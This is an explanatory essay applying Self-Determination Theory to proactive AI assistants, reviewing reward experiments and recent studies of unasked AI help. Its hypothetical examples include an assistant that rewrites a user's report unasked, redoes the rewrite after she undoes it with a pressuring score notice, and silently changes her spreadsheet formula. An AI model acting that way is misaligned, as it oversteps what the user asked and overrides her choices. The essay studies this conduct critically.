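# Self-Determination Theory and when AI assistants should yield to their users

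## What does Self-Determination Theory say people need?

Self-Determination Theory (SDT) is a theory of human motivation that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from experiments Deci ran in the early 1970s. Its central claim is that everyone has three basic psychological needs, for autonomy, competence and relatedness. People do well when their surroundings let them meet these needs and badly when their surroundings prevent it. Psychologists have used the theory to study classrooms, workplaces, sports teams and clinics. More recently, software designers have used it as a guide to how technology affects its users. That technology now includes AI assistants that start work without being asked.

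Suppose an analyst at a housing charity has finished two sections of a quarterly report and has only notes for the third. When she comes back from lunch, the AI assistant in her word processor has rewritten the whole report and turned her notes into paragraphs. The figures are right, and the prose is smoother than hers. She reads it, presses undo, and goes back to her notes.

Should the assistant have left the draft alone, and now that she has undone its work, should it leave the next section alone too? Doing whatever she wants isn't enough of a rule, because the assistant acted before she had said what she wanted, and her undo fits several different wants. She may dislike the new wording, want the practice, want the report to be hers, or just hate surprises. People also accept help that they later regret. Any rule for when an assistant should yield (hold back, stop or undo its work because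 the user chooses otherwise) must consider what is at stake for her besides the quality of the text. SDT may explain what that is.

*The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) describes autonomy as volition, which means acting willingly and in line with one's own values. Autonomy is different from independence, so the analyst can follow a template her manager chose without losing autonomy, as long as she agrees with the reasons for it. Competence is feeling effective and able to develop one's abilities. Relatedness is caring for other people and having them care in return.

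The rewrite affects at least two of these needs. It affects autonomy because her text changed without her choosing it. It may also undermine her sense of competence more than a clumsy rewrite would have, because it is better than what she wrote, and a good paragraph by someone else isn't evidence of what she can do. Relatedness could be involved too, depending on facts that aren't in the document, such as whether the report goes to colleagues who will read it as her own words to them.

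### Needs and preferences

SDT counts a desire as a basic need only if satisfying it is essential to well-being and frustrating it makes passivity, distress and defensiveness more likely. In *Basic psychological need theory*, Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) class a child's need for a toy and a worn-out adult's need for a holiday as desires, not basic needs. They list nine criteria, five of them basic: a need must be psychological and not bodily, essential, part of evolved human nature, universal, and distinct, which rules out things people want only because some other need has gone unmet. The other four follow from these; one is that a need must help explain why some social settings are good for people and others bad.

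Researchers have proposed adding a fourth need, such as novelty, morality or beneficence (the sense of doing others good). Beneficence contributed to well-being beyond the contribution of the existing three needs. But when Frank Martela and Ryan measured the opposite experience, of having a bad effect on others, it predicted no ill-being beyond what frustration of the existing three already predicted. They concluded that beneficence probably improves people's lives without being a need. Whether novelty and morality are needs is still unsettled.

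Deci and Ryan compare people's psychological needs to a plant's need for water. We know that plants need water because they flourish with it and wither without it, and Deci and Ryan propose the same test for people, using vitality and mental health as the measures. Whether a person has a need therefore doesn't depend on her opinion of it. Deci and Ryan assert that there are no cases of healthy development in which someone went without one of the three needs, "whether or not the individuals consciously valued these needs". On this view, a user who says she doesn't care about autonomy should still be worse off without it.

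According to Self-Determination Theory, an unusually intense wish to control a situation is likely to be compensation for needs that were thwarted earlier, rather than a sign of an especially large need. People whose needs go unmet also don't always protest. A hungry person thinks about food more and more, but people who go without autonomy or relatedness often adapt, find substitutes and stop trying for the real thing. If that's right, a user who never presses undo may be content or may have given up, and a log of her clicks would look much the same either way.

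If wanting something very badly can be a sign of damage, and not wanting it is no evidence against needing it, then users' own statements can do little to refute the theory. But the theory still makes predictions about how people fare, and those can turn out false. Another worry is that a designer who believed the theory could feel entitled to overrule users for their own good. The theory offers a reason against this, since overruling people tends to thwart their autonomy, but concern for a user's competence might sometimes favor it.

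The evidence that these needs are universal is fairly good. Vansteenkiste and colleagues cite a study by Louis Tay and Ed Diener, with samples from 123 countries, in which each need was independently linked to well-being. Most of those links held after controlling for income and for needs such as food, shelter and safety. According to the theory, people can meet the needs in different ways, and some may want them more than others do, but how much they want them makes little difference to who benefits.

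The claim that all three needs are necessary is harder to test. People with more need satisfaction could tend to be happier even if a few thrive without, say, relatedness. Two recent sets of workplace studies addressed this problem with necessary condition analysis, which plots need satisfaction along the bottom of a graph and well-being up the side. If a need is necessary, the upper left corner, where people would be flourishing with very little satisfaction of that need, should be nearly empty, and the size of the empty area measures the effect. Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Are basic psychological needs necessary?*, applied the method to 550 employees in Germany and 417 in the UK and the US and found general support for the claim, most clearly for intrinsic motivation and vigour. Olafsen and Marescaux (2025), in *The bare necessities*, also concluded that their results validate the assumption,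 but the results varied by need. According to *Future directions for self-determination theory* (Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan, 2025), that study generally found autonomy and the absence of competence frustration to be necessary, but did not consistently find this for relatedness.

*Questionable necessity effects of basic psychological needs at work*, a reply to Ding and Kuvaas, disputes their findings. One reason for caution is that any strong positive correlation between having these needs met and doing well means that few people do well with unmet needs, whether or not the needs are strictly necessary. There is a great deal of support for the claim that people generally do worse when these needs go unmet, but the stricter claim that nobody thrives without all three is unproven.

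### Satisfaction, frustration and a disputed third state

SDT researchers at first measured only how well a need was satisfied, and treated low satisfaction as the worst result. In 2011 Bartholomew and colleagues measured satisfaction and frustration separately in athletes. Frustration predicted burnout symptoms, eating problems and negative mood even after accounting for low satisfaction, so it seemed to cause harm of its own.

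Olafsen, Halvari and Frølund (2021), in *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Need Frustration at Work Scale*, use workplace examples to distinguish a lack of need satisfaction from need frustration. An employee who has no choices lacks autonomy satisfaction, but if her boss forces her to do a task in a certain way, her autonomy is frustrated. Similarly, she might lack a skill without being told she can't do the job, or have little in common with a group without being shut out of it. A person whose need is frustrated is also not satisfied, but a person can lack satisfaction without being frustrated.

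Some researchers fill that gap with a third state, unfulfilment, in which a person feels that a need has been neglected. Huyghebaert-Zouaghi, Ntoumanis and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing the Conceptualization and Measurement of Psychological Need States*, define it for each need at work. Workers' need for autonomy is unfulfilled when they are unsure whether they may make decisions or unclear about the reasons for their tasks. Their need for competence is unfulfilled when they aren't performing or improving as they would like, and their need for relatedness when they feel they don't fit in.

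The analyst's need for autonomy can be satisfied, frustrated or unfulfilled. It is satisfied when she asks the assistant for a summary table and puts it where it serves her argument, so the report feels like hers. It is frustrated when the assistant rewrites her draft, she undoes the change, and it rewrites the draft again with a notice that her wording falls below the charity's clarity score. She feels pushed. In the third case, the assistant never changes her sentences, but it puts every document into the same template without giving a reason, and she can't tell whether she may use an order of her own. Nobody is pushing her, but after a few weeks she stops caring what order the sections come in, which is roughly what unfulfilment looks like.

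These are all states of the analyst. The software's behaviour may cause them, but it is easy to confuse the cause with the state. Reeve, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Extending self-determination theory's dual-process model to a new tripartite model*, criticise existing questionnaires for items such as feeling pressure to do too many things, which mix a feeling with the circumstances that presumably produced it. A count of how often an assistant interrupts describes only the circumstances and doesn't measure frustration.

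Researchers have not settled whether unfulfilment is a separate state. Bhavsar and colleagues, who proposed the name in 2020, could not separate it statistically when they modelled it alongside satisfaction and frustration, but Huyghebaert-Zouaghi and colleagues could, in French-speaking and English-speaking employees. Reeve and colleagues call their version "dormant", because they thought earlier versions overlapped too much with frustration. In their survey of 320 American high school students, adding the dormant state improved the prediction of all five signs of diminished functioning they measured, including disengagement. In another survey of 457 students, they modelled the satisfied, frustrated and dormant states as products of supporting, controlling and neglecting teachers. They acknowledge that the third state remains controversial, and the evidence for it comes mostly from questionnaires.

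The distinction still seems worth keeping for assistants, because fixing a pushy assistant means removing a behavior, while fixing a neglectful one means adding one. Users may also respond differently to the two. Dalgas, Ntoumanis and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the process of restoring psychological needs after incidences of frustration*, interviewed 42 Danish adults about sport and exercise. People whose frustration came from outside pressure tended to withdraw from the activity, while people with unfulfilled needs tended to try harder to put things right. It is far from certain that this carries over to software, but if it does, the analyst would abandon the assistant that keeps rewriting her work and look through the settings of the one that ignores her.

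### One report, six kinds of motivation

In SDT, Deci and Ryan also classify people's reasons for acting, ordering them by how far the person has made each reason her own. Internalisation, the process of adopting as one's own a value or rule that first came from outside, accounts for the middle of the range. The analyst's reason for doing the quarterly report could fall anywhere in that range.

| Kind of motivation | Why she writes the report | Controlled or autonomous |
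|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | She doesn't. She thinks nothing will come of it, or that she can't do it. | Neither |
| External regulation | Her manager will withhold her bonus if it is late. | Controlled |
| Introjected regulation | She would be ashamed to be the one who didn't hand it in. | Mostly controlled, by pressure she puts on herself |
| Identified regulation | She thinks the trustees need the figures to decide which hostels to repair. | Mostly autonomous |
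| Integrated regulation | Accounting openly for other people's money fits with everything else she stands for. | Autonomous |
| Intrinsic motivation | She enjoys working out what the figures mean. | Autonomous |

Outsiders most easily miss the difference between introjected and identified regulation. In both cases, a person acts without anyone supervising her. But with an introjected reason, she has taken in a rule without agreeing to it (Deci and Ryan borrow the image of swallowing something whole), and she enforces it on herself with guilt and pride. In a 1989 study of schoolchildren by Ryan and James Connell, both kinds of reason were associated with trying hard, and parents described both kinds of children as motivated, so effort alone doesn't show which kind of motivation is behind it. The introjected reasons were also associated with anxiety and coping badly after failure, and the identified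 ones with enjoyment and coping well.

Integrated regulation, at the top of the range, is still not intrinsic motivation. Even if the analyst believes wholeheartedly in open accounts, she is writing for a purpose beyond the writing itself. Deci and Ryan don't expect a fully internalised reason to make the task enjoyable, but they still count acting on it as fully self-determined.

The needs are conditions for moving along the range. Feeling close to her colleagues and able to do the work can be enough for the analyst to take on their standards in introjected form. To make the standards her own, she also needs support for autonomy, which leaves her free to examine and perhaps modify them. Intrinsic motivation depends on autonomy and competence too, although people rarely act in order to meet a need. Deci and Ryan describe a man who plays the piano in the evening and loses himself in the music.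 He wouldn't enjoy it if someone forced him to play or if he couldn't manage the piece, but he isn't playing in order to feel autonomous or competent. An assistant that looked for the user's "competence goals" would probably be looking for the wrong thing.

The effect of the unasked rewrite therefore depends on why the analyst was writing. If she was writing for her bonus, the assistant has saved her a chore, and she might well have kept the new version. If she was writing for the trustees, the value of the rewrite depends largely on whether it gives them a clearer account. If she liked working out what the figures meant, the assistant has done the part she enjoyed and left her the proofreading. Deci and Ryan were not writing about software, but their classification suggests that the same help can take nothing from one user and the whole point of the task from another, even if the two documents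 are identical.

### From reward experiments to AI assistants

In 1971 and 1972, Deci reported experiments in which people he had paid to do an interesting activity did less of it afterwards than they had before. These results were hard to reconcile with the still influential behaviourist view that reinforcement explains all learned behaviour. By 1975, Deci was proposing that intrinsic motivation rests on needs to feel competent and self-determined. The idea of a need for competence drew on Robert White's 1959 argument that people have an inborn drive to affect their surroundings, and the idea of a need for self-determination drew on Richard deCharms's writing about the wish to be the origin of one's own actions. Deci and Ryan brought the work together in a 1985 book, *Intrinsic Motivation and Self-Determination in Human Behavior*.

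Relatedness had a smaller part in that early research, although the researchers found by accident that children showed very little interest in an enjoyable task when the adult in the room ignored them. It became hard to leave out once the researchers began studying internalisation, because people adopt values more readily from those they feel connected to. The 2000 article formally set out all three needs, and the claims about them now form Basic Psychological Need Theory, one of six "mini-theories". *Brick by Brick* (Ryan and Deci, 2019) traces how the six emerged. Howard and colleagues count 1,795 new articles naming SDT in their title or abstract in 2020, up from 33 in 2000.

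The theory reached technology design mainly through video games, where researchers used the needs to explain what makes play satisfying. In 2018 Dorian Peters and colleagues published METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), a model for applying the needs to technology in general, and by 2021 other researchers had derived guidelines for conversational agents. In *Wellbeing supportive design* (2021), Peters turned the research into 14 rules of thumb for designers, such as giving a meaningful reason for what a system does, and argued that any technology should at least meet the three needs. Peters took the rules largely from a handbook of the theory and from guidelines for coaching, behaviour change and crisis communication, so they apply to interfaces what psychologists had learned about teachers, therapists and coaches. Howard and colleagues mention more recent work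 on software that manages gig workers and on how to introduce AI in ways that support the needs.

Timing is an issue with AI assistants in a way it mostly isn't with forms or menus. An assistant is proactive if it can start helping without a request. Help is reactive if the user asked for it and anticipatory if nobody did. The assistant may offer anticipatory help and wait for the user to accept, or provide it at once, as it did with the analyst's report. An override is any act by which a user refuses, stops, reverses or forbids something the assistant does. The analyst's undo reversed one rewrite but forbade nothing, so an assistant that interpreted it as narrowly as possible would start on her next section in the morning.

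## What separates supportive help from controlling help?

The analyst undid a rewrite she hadn't asked for, but on another day she might welcome a correction from the same assistant. SDT researchers explain the difference mostly with cognitive evaluation theory, the oldest of the six mini-theories. It describes how outside events, such as rewards, deadlines, praise and corrections, change a person's intrinsic motivation. Deci sketched it in the early 1970s to explain his experiments with rewards, and much of the evidence for it still comes from studies of rewards.

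### Two aspects of one event

According to the theory, an outside event affects a person's motivation through what it means to them. Suppose the assistant tells the analyst that her last summary was clear enough to read without the appendix. The message has an informational aspect because she learns from it that she is good at something. It may also have a controlling aspect if she feels pressure to write the next summary the same way. The effect on her motivation depends on which aspect she feels more strongly.

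If she mostly feels the controlling aspect, her "perceived locus of causality", the theory's term for where a person thinks her action comes from, shifts outside her. She used to write summaries because the figures interested her, but now she seems to be writing them for the praise, so her intrinsic motivation falls. If she mostly feels the informational aspect, she feels more competent and her motivation rises, but only if she also feels that the work is her own doing. Deci and Ryan (1987), in *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, add that an event can also lead someone to think she can't do the task at all, which lowers her motivation without pressuring her. They think negative feedback usually works this way.

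Deci and Ryan classify an event as controlling partly by its average effect on intrinsic motivation, so saying that deadlines lower motivation because they are controlling risks being circular. Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the event the same and change only how people are likely to interpret it. In 1983, Ryan, Mims and Koestner offered two groups of students $3 for doing well on some puzzles. They told both groups that they had done well, but for one group they added "just as you should". That group showed less intrinsic motivation afterwards.

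### Deci's puzzle experiments

In *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), Deci defines an intrinsically motivated person as one who "receives no apparent rewards except the activity itself". To measure this, he needed to watch people when they had nothing else to gain. He had 24 participants work on Soma puzzles, in which the player fits blocks together to match a drawing, in three sessions on different days. In the middle of a session, the experimenter made an excuse and left the room for eight minutes. The participants could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else they liked, while an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Researchers call this the free-choice measure, and most later experiments on intrinsic motivation use some version of it.

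Nobody received money in the first session. In the second, Deci offered one group a dollar for each puzzle they solved, and in the third he told them the budget had run out. He never mentioned money to the other group. The paid group spent much less free time on the puzzles in the third session than in the first, while the unpaid group's time fell by less. Behaviourists would have expected the paid group to return to roughly where they started.

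By itself this is weak evidence. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, point out that the result was only marginally significant and that journals would probably reject the article today. Deci's second experiment was even smaller. At a college newspaper, he paid one team of four headline writers 50 cents a headline for three weeks and then stopped, while a second team worked without extra pay throughout. The second team kept getting faster and the first hardly improved, but speed is a questionable measure of how much someone enjoys writing headlines.

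The third experiment repeated the puzzle sessions with praise in place of money. In the abstract of *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci reports that praise tended to increase intrinsic motivation. More exactly, the praised group's interest held steady while the control group's declined. In a 1972 follow-up, Deci paid some people just for turning up and found no loss of intrinsic motivation. This fits the theory well, because money that doesn't depend on the puzzles gives people little reason to think they are solving them for money.

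Other researchers have since found the effect with different people and activities. Warneken and Tomasello (2008) studied toddlers of about 20 months, who tried to help an adult reach or pick up an object nearly 90% of the time. The adult did not respond to some children, thanked others, and gave the rest a cube that operated a jingling toy. When the children came back, those who had received cubes helped less than the other two groups.

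Murayama and colleagues (2010) had people play a stopwatch game in a brain scanner. Half expected money for each success, and the other half received a comparable sum as a surprise afterwards. The people who expected money then played less in their free time. In a second session without rewards, they also showed less activity in brain areas that respond to reward. Since both groups received money, the difference seems to come from having played for the money.

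### How large is the effect, and who disputes it?

In 1999, Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined the results of 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. They reported effects as *d*, the difference in average motivation between rewarded and unrewarded people, measured in standard deviations. A negative *d* means the rewarded people were less motivated than the unrewarded people.

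| What the person received | Effect on free-choice behaviour | Effect on self-reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| A reward for finishing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| A reward for doing it well | −0.28 | No significant effect |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |

These effects are modest. If scores follow a normal distribution, a *d* of −0.40 means that about 66% of unrewarded people would spend more free time on the task than the average rewarded person, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effects on self-reported interest were smaller than those on behavior. Positive feedback helped adults more reliably than children, and rewards did no significant harm when the task was already boring.

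Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded in a 1994 meta-analysis that the harm from rewards was limited and easy to prevent. Two years later, Cameron and Robert Eisenberger called the harm a "myth" in *American Psychologist*. The 1999 analysis was partly a reply to them. Deci, Koestner and Ryan listed numerical errors and misclassified studies in the earlier work, and in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001) they still called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed.

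Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron answered with two new meta-analyses, one of which seemed to show that rewards increase people's sense of self-determination. Deci, Ryan and Koestner replied in *The undermining effect is a reality after all* (1999) that this confused locus of control with locus of causality. Locus of control is whether a person thinks the outcome depends on what she does. Someone paid a dollar per puzzle has plenty of control in that sense, because she decides how much she earns, but she may still feel that the money is why she is doing it, which is an external locus of causality. The objection seems right to the extent that the studies measured control over outcomes. It also matters for software, because a user can have many settings to adjust and still feel pressured.

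Cameron, Banko and Pierce continued the dispute in 2001 with another meta-analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, which separated interesting tasks from dull ones. They concluded that rewards aren't harmful in general, but they did find harm when people expected a tangible reward for an interesting task and the reward had little to do with how well they performed. Praise helped. The two sides now agreed on more than you would expect from their papers' titles. They still disagreed about rewards for doing well, which Cameron and colleagues found to be harmless or even helpful, and about how much teachers and managers should worry about the harm.

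The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. If rewards work by changing where people think their actions come from, we might expect rewarded people to say they acted for the reward. Kruglanski, Alon and Lewis (1972) asked 36 rewarded fifth graders why they had played some games the week before, and only two mentioned the reward. Other researchers found changes in intrinsic motivation without any change in perceived competence or in where people thought their actions came from. People may just be bad at reporting their own motives. If so, asking users whether an assistant made them feel controlled would miss some of the effect.

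In 1989, the behaviourist Alyce Dickinson suggested a simpler explanation, that people may get tired of an activity they have repeated many times. This could explain some of the drop in Deci's first experiment if the dollar made people work harder at the puzzles. It explains the 1983 experiment less well, because the groups differed only in whether the experimenter added a few words about what they should do.

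### How people come to accept a dull task

A lot of the work people do with an assistant was never enjoyable, so there is little intrinsic motivation to lose. When the analyst has to label 300 expense lines by hostel, it matters whether she comes to see the labelling as worth doing. In *Facilitating Internalization*, Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994) used a boring computer task to test what helps people see a task that way. They varied whether the experimenter gave a reason for the task, whether the experimenter acknowledged that people might find it dull, and whether the instructions conveyed a choice or used pressuring words such as "should" and "must". Afterwards, they left people free to stop and recorded whether they kept going.

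All three elements promoted internalisation. Someone might carry on with a boring task out of guilt or politeness, so the researchers also compared what people did with how they felt about it. When the experimenter had provided at least two of the elements, the people who carried on longest tended to find the task useful and feel free to do it. With one element or none, persistence wasn't associated with those feelings, which the researchers took as a sign of introjection. The experiment suggests that a controlling assistant could also get the 300 lines labelled, and that counting finished lines wouldn't show whether the help had been supportive or controlling.

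An assistant can give people structure and still support their autonomy. In *More Direction but Less Freedom*, Mutter, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran three online experiments with 1,176 people, some of whom had to follow rules in an open-ended writing activity. The rules seemed to increase enjoyment by giving people a sense of direction, but also to reduce it by restricting their freedom. The indirect benefits were small (standardised effects between 0.09 and 0.17), but they suggest that a template isn't necessarily a form of control. The assistant that put all the analyst's documents into the same template might have helped her if it had explained the template and let her change it.

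### What counts as controlling

Researchers have tested some of the following behaviours more thoroughly than others. Unless otherwise noted, the experiments are ones that Deci and Ryan review.

- Pressuring language: words such as "should", "must" and "have to". Ryan (1982) found that even praise did less for students' intrinsic motivation when the experimenter added that they had done as they should.
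- Surveillance: a video camera lowered intrinsic motivation in both children and college students. Telling people that someone would evaluate their work had a similar effect, even when the evaluations turned out to be positive.
- Deadlines: Amabile, DeJong and Lepper (1976) found that setting a deadline for an interesting activity made people less interested in it afterwards. Threats work similarly. People who solved puzzles to avoid an unpleasant noise were less interested in the puzzles later.
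- Contingent rewards: these are rewards that depend on doing, finishing or excelling at the task. Simons (2016), in *Psychological Frameworks for Persuasive Information and Communications Technologies*, warns developers that points and leaderboards can have the same drawback, so that someone who runs to climb a leaderboard may stop when her rank stops rising.
- Conditional regard: warmth or approval that a person receives only when she behaves as the other party wants. It is mostly a concern for software that acts as a companion.
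- Guilt: as with introjected reasons generally, the pressure comes from inside. Software can still set it off, for example by labelling the refuse button "No, I don't care about accuracy".

The list describes how people usually respond to each item, but the way someone delivers it can change the response. Koestner and colleagues (1984) asked six- and seven-year-olds to keep neat while painting. Some children heard the limits as orders. Others heard them in softer language, from an adult who acknowledged that they might not want to be neat. The children given orders lost interest in painting, while those who heard the softer language stayed as interested as children who had no limits at all. Judges also rated the paintings by the softer-language group as more creative than those by the children given orders.

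Controlling help may also lead people to ask for less choice later. In a 1982 experiment by Haddad, children aged 10 and 11 worked on anagrams and heard praise in either controlling or neutral language. They then said how many of the next four anagrams they wanted to pick themselves. Those who had heard controlling praise asked to pick fewer, though this was mainly true of the girls. If adults respond to software the same way, a user who lets an assistant decide everything may have learned to do so from the assistant, and her willingness would be poor evidence that its help suits her.

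Controlling help may look effective while it is happening. In another 1982 experiment, Deci and four colleagues asked volunteers to teach other people to solve spatial puzzles, and stressed to some of them that their students had to reach a high standard. The teachers under pressure talked roughly three times as much as the others, gave more orders and tended to hand over the solutions. Their students assembled twice as many puzzles as the other students but solved only a fifth as many on their own. A company that judges its assistant by the number of tasks it completes puts the developers in roughly the same position as those teachers.

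### One correction, delivered four ways

Suppose the analyst's spreadsheet adds up the beds in the charity's hostels. Her formula stops one row short, so it leaves out the 14 beds at Elm Street and gives 412 instead of 426. The assistant could respond in at least four ways.

1. Silent change: it extends the formula without telling her. The cell now reads 426.
2. Friendly change: it extends the formula and leaves a note: "Your total stopped one row short, so I've added Elm Street's 14 beds. You may have left them out on purpose, in which case just undo this."
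3. Pressing alert: it leaves the formula alone and displays a warning: "You should fix this total before 5 pm. Careful analysts check their ranges, and your accuracy score will drop if you don't."
4. Reasoned offer: it leaves the formula alone and displays a message: "This total stops one row short, so it leaves out Elm Street's 14 beds. If you didn't intend that, I can add them, or you can edit the formula yourself."

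The table shows how each of these scores on the six controlling behaviours and on the elements of autonomy support. A message counts as surveillance only if it would make her feel watched and judged, because the assistant has to read the spreadsheet in every case.

| | Silent change | Friendly change | Pressing alert | Reasoned offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressuring language | No | No | Yes | No |
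| Surveillance | No | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline | No | No | Yes | No |
| Contingent reward or penalty | No | No | Yes | No |
| Conditional regard | No | No | No | No |
| Guilt | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Controlling behaviours** | **0** | **0** | **5** | **0** |
| Gives a reason for the correction | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Considers her point of view | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lets her choose before anything changes | No | No | Only at a cost | Yes |

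The silent change shows none of the listed controlling behaviours, so it scores as well as the reasoned offer, which can't be right. This happens because the list comes from studies of teachers, experimenters and managers, who needed words, rewards or monitoring to get someone else to do something. An assistant that can edit the cell itself doesn't need to pressure anyone.

The elements of autonomy support are better for identifying the problem, because the silent change comes with no reason and no choice. But cognitive evaluation theory explains little about the change until the analyst discovers it, because an event she doesn't know about has no meaning for her. She may find out when a trustee asks why the total has gone up since the last draft. She could then easily feel that the figures aren't hers and that something has been monitoring her work. If she never finds out, the theory gives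 no reason to expect her motivation to suffer, even though she is putting her name to a number she didn't produce.

The friendly change and the pressing alert show that help can respect the user in its wording but not in its form (who acts and when), or the reverse. The friendly change is worded considerately, but the assistant has already made the decision. The pressing alert is unpleasant, even though it leaves her in full control of the spreadsheet. A developer who checked only whether the user approves every edit would accept the alert and reject the friendly change, while one who checked only the tone would do the opposite.

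It's hard to say which of the two is worse for her. The 1983 experiment suggests that the alert's wording would do some harm by itself. The painting experiment suggests that considerate wording can make up for a restriction, so the friendly wording of the change may help. But those children still did all their own painting, whereas the assistant has done part of the analyst's work. For a slip in a formula, many people would probably prefer the friendly change to an alert or an offer they have to answer. That seems much less likely for the paragraph in which she explains why the number of beds fell.

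Early attempts to apply SDT to assistants did not have to deal much with the difference between supportive and controlling help. *Designing Conversational Agents* (Yang and Aurisicchio, 2021) derived ten guidelines from interviews with 14 users of Alexa, Google Assistant and Cortana. The guidelines include telling users what the system can do, holding effective and socially appropriate conversations, and being open about data. The interviewees' sense of autonomy depended on how flexible the conversation was, how far they could personalise the assistant and whether they controlled their data. These are sensible things to ask for, but the interviews took place in 2019, when voice assistants mostly waited for a command. The study also explored autonomy partly by asking how much control people felt they had over the agent, which is closer to locus of control than to locus of causality.

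A more recent framework for exercise apps separates who controls the guidance from how the guidance feels. *Conceptualising an Initial Design Space for Guidance in Digital Physical Activity Support* (2026) includes these among its nine dimensions for describing guidance. Control ranges from the system to the user and includes whether the user can override the guidance. How the guidance feels includes its tone, which can be encouraging, neutral or corrective. The framework is conceptual and doesn't rank the combinations, but a designer can use it to describe an app that has an encouraging tone and doesn't let users override its guidance. For an assistant that edits people's work, the designer would also have to record whether the user knows that anything has changed.

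## How do people react when an assistant helps unasked?

The studies behind cognitive evaluation theory involved human teachers, experimenters and managers, and users might react differently to software that steps in unasked. Researchers have begun to test this. Most have asked people to imagine an assistant or given them a simulated one, but two studies from 2026 tested working assistants with employees of large technology companies. The experiments mostly found that unasked help has negative psychological effects. The field studies also found irritation, but some users were glad of the help.

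### A pop-up and a finished draft

*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants imagined themselves in short written scenarios. In the first, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a client presentation as part of a consulting team. Half imagined asking for help, and the other half imagined a message popping up as they worked: "Hey, let me help you with this." The sender then asked for the data and promised some ideas for the next meeting. For some participants the helper was ChatGPT, and for others it was a colleague called Taylor who used almost the same words.

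Participants then rated their self-threat, meaning how much the episode challenged their sense of themselves as good or successful. They rated their agreement with five statements from 1 to 7, such as that the helper "makes me question my competence" or "is challenging my status". They also rated how willing they would be to accept the help, how useful they found the tool, and how likely they would be to recommend that their company keep using it.

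The second experiment had 571 participants and used an invented PowerPoint add-on called PPointAI as the helper. This time Harari and Amir split unasked help into two kinds. Some participants read an offer that ended "Would you like me to proceed?" Others read that the add-on had taken the liberty of generating ideas from their data and was attaching a draft presentation. A third group asked for help themselves.

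| Scenario | Self-threat (1–7) | Willingness to accept help (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor, asked | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Taylor, unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, asked | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PPointAI, asked | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PPointAI, unasked offer | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PPointAI, unasked draft | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unasked help was more threatening than requested help in both experiments. In the first, the difference between asked and unasked help accounted for about 6% of the variance in self-threat, mostly because of the colleague, Taylor. Calculated from the published averages, *d* was about 0.8 for Taylor and 0.24 for ChatGPT. The gap for ChatGPT is smaller partly because people found it more threatening than Taylor even when they had asked for its help. Harari and Amir suspect that give and take between colleagues makes needing help less threatening, and that this doesn't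 apply to software. In the second experiment, *d* was about 0.35 for the offer and 0.29 for the draft.

These effects are fairly small. Average self-threat was below the midpoint of the scale in every group, and average willingness to accept the help was above it. The typical participant was a little less keen on unasked help but would still have used it.

Participants rated the draft as more anticipatory than the offer, but they didn't find the offer any less threatening (*p* = .518), and its average threat rating was slightly higher. This is the more awkward result for designers, because asking first is the obvious way to make an assistant less pushy. The two could still differ. If the groups were about the same size, the data are compatible with the offer being anywhere from 0.18 points less threatening than the draft to 0.36 points more. Asking first could therefore have removed up to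 half of the threat the draft added, but there is no sign that it removed any.

Neither experiment tested help that changes someone's work, so asking first may still matter in those cases. PPointAI attached its draft as a separate file and left the participant's own slides alone. The assistant that rewrote the analyst's report and the one that silently extended her formula both changed her work.

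Harari and Amir also argue that self-threat is part of why people turn down unasked help. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. In the second experiment, the offer raised self-threat by 0.46 points, and each extra point of self-threat went with a drop of 0.47 in willingness to accept help. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.22, out of a total difference of 0.50 between the offer and the requested help. So self-threat would account for a bit under half of people's reluctance. The indirect effects were significant for all three outcomes in both experiments. But they measured self-threat in the same questionnaire as the outcomes and didn't manipulate it, so someone who dislikes pop-ups may have rated the assistant badly on every question.

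### Wounded self-image or thwarted needs?

Harari and Amir base their explanation mainly on self-affirmation theory, not SDT. According to self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele developed in the 1980s, people try to maintain a view of themselves as capable and good, and they become defensive when something damages it. Unasked help can damage this view because it implies that they can't manage alone.

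SDT also predicts that people will tend to react badly to unasked help, because it can undermine their sense of competence by implying that they lack ability, and their autonomy by taking a decision away from them. The two theories differ on whether asking first should help. If the problem is the implied insult, an offer is about as insulting as a finished draft. If autonomy matters separately, an offer should do less harm, since nothing happens until the user agrees. The second experiment's result fits the self-threat explanation better. However, none of the five self-threat statements is about choice or pressure, so the offer could have protected people's autonomy without affecting their scores. Harari and Amir say that they weren't trying to rule out autonomy as an explanation.

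The theories also lead to different remedies. Harari and Amir suggest testing whether it helps to affirm the user's competence before offering help. Someone working from SDT would probably first give the user a reason and a real choice, and would worry that the compliment might feel like steering.

*When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024) did start from SDT. Its 92 participants imagined writing code for a new feature and taking longer than usual. In one version, they asked an assistant called CoCreator to take over the whole task. In the other, CoCreator contacted them and offered to take it over. At the end of both versions, participants had to type YES to confirm, so the unasked help was again only an offer.

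People who imagined the unasked offer reported a greater loss of confidence in their own competence (4.21 against 3.45 on a 7-point scale) and expected to be less satisfied with the system (3.14 against 4.23). The loss of confidence was greater among people who said they knew more about AI. (Harari and Amir describe this as an effect of how much the AI knows, but the questionnaire asked participants about their own knowledge.)

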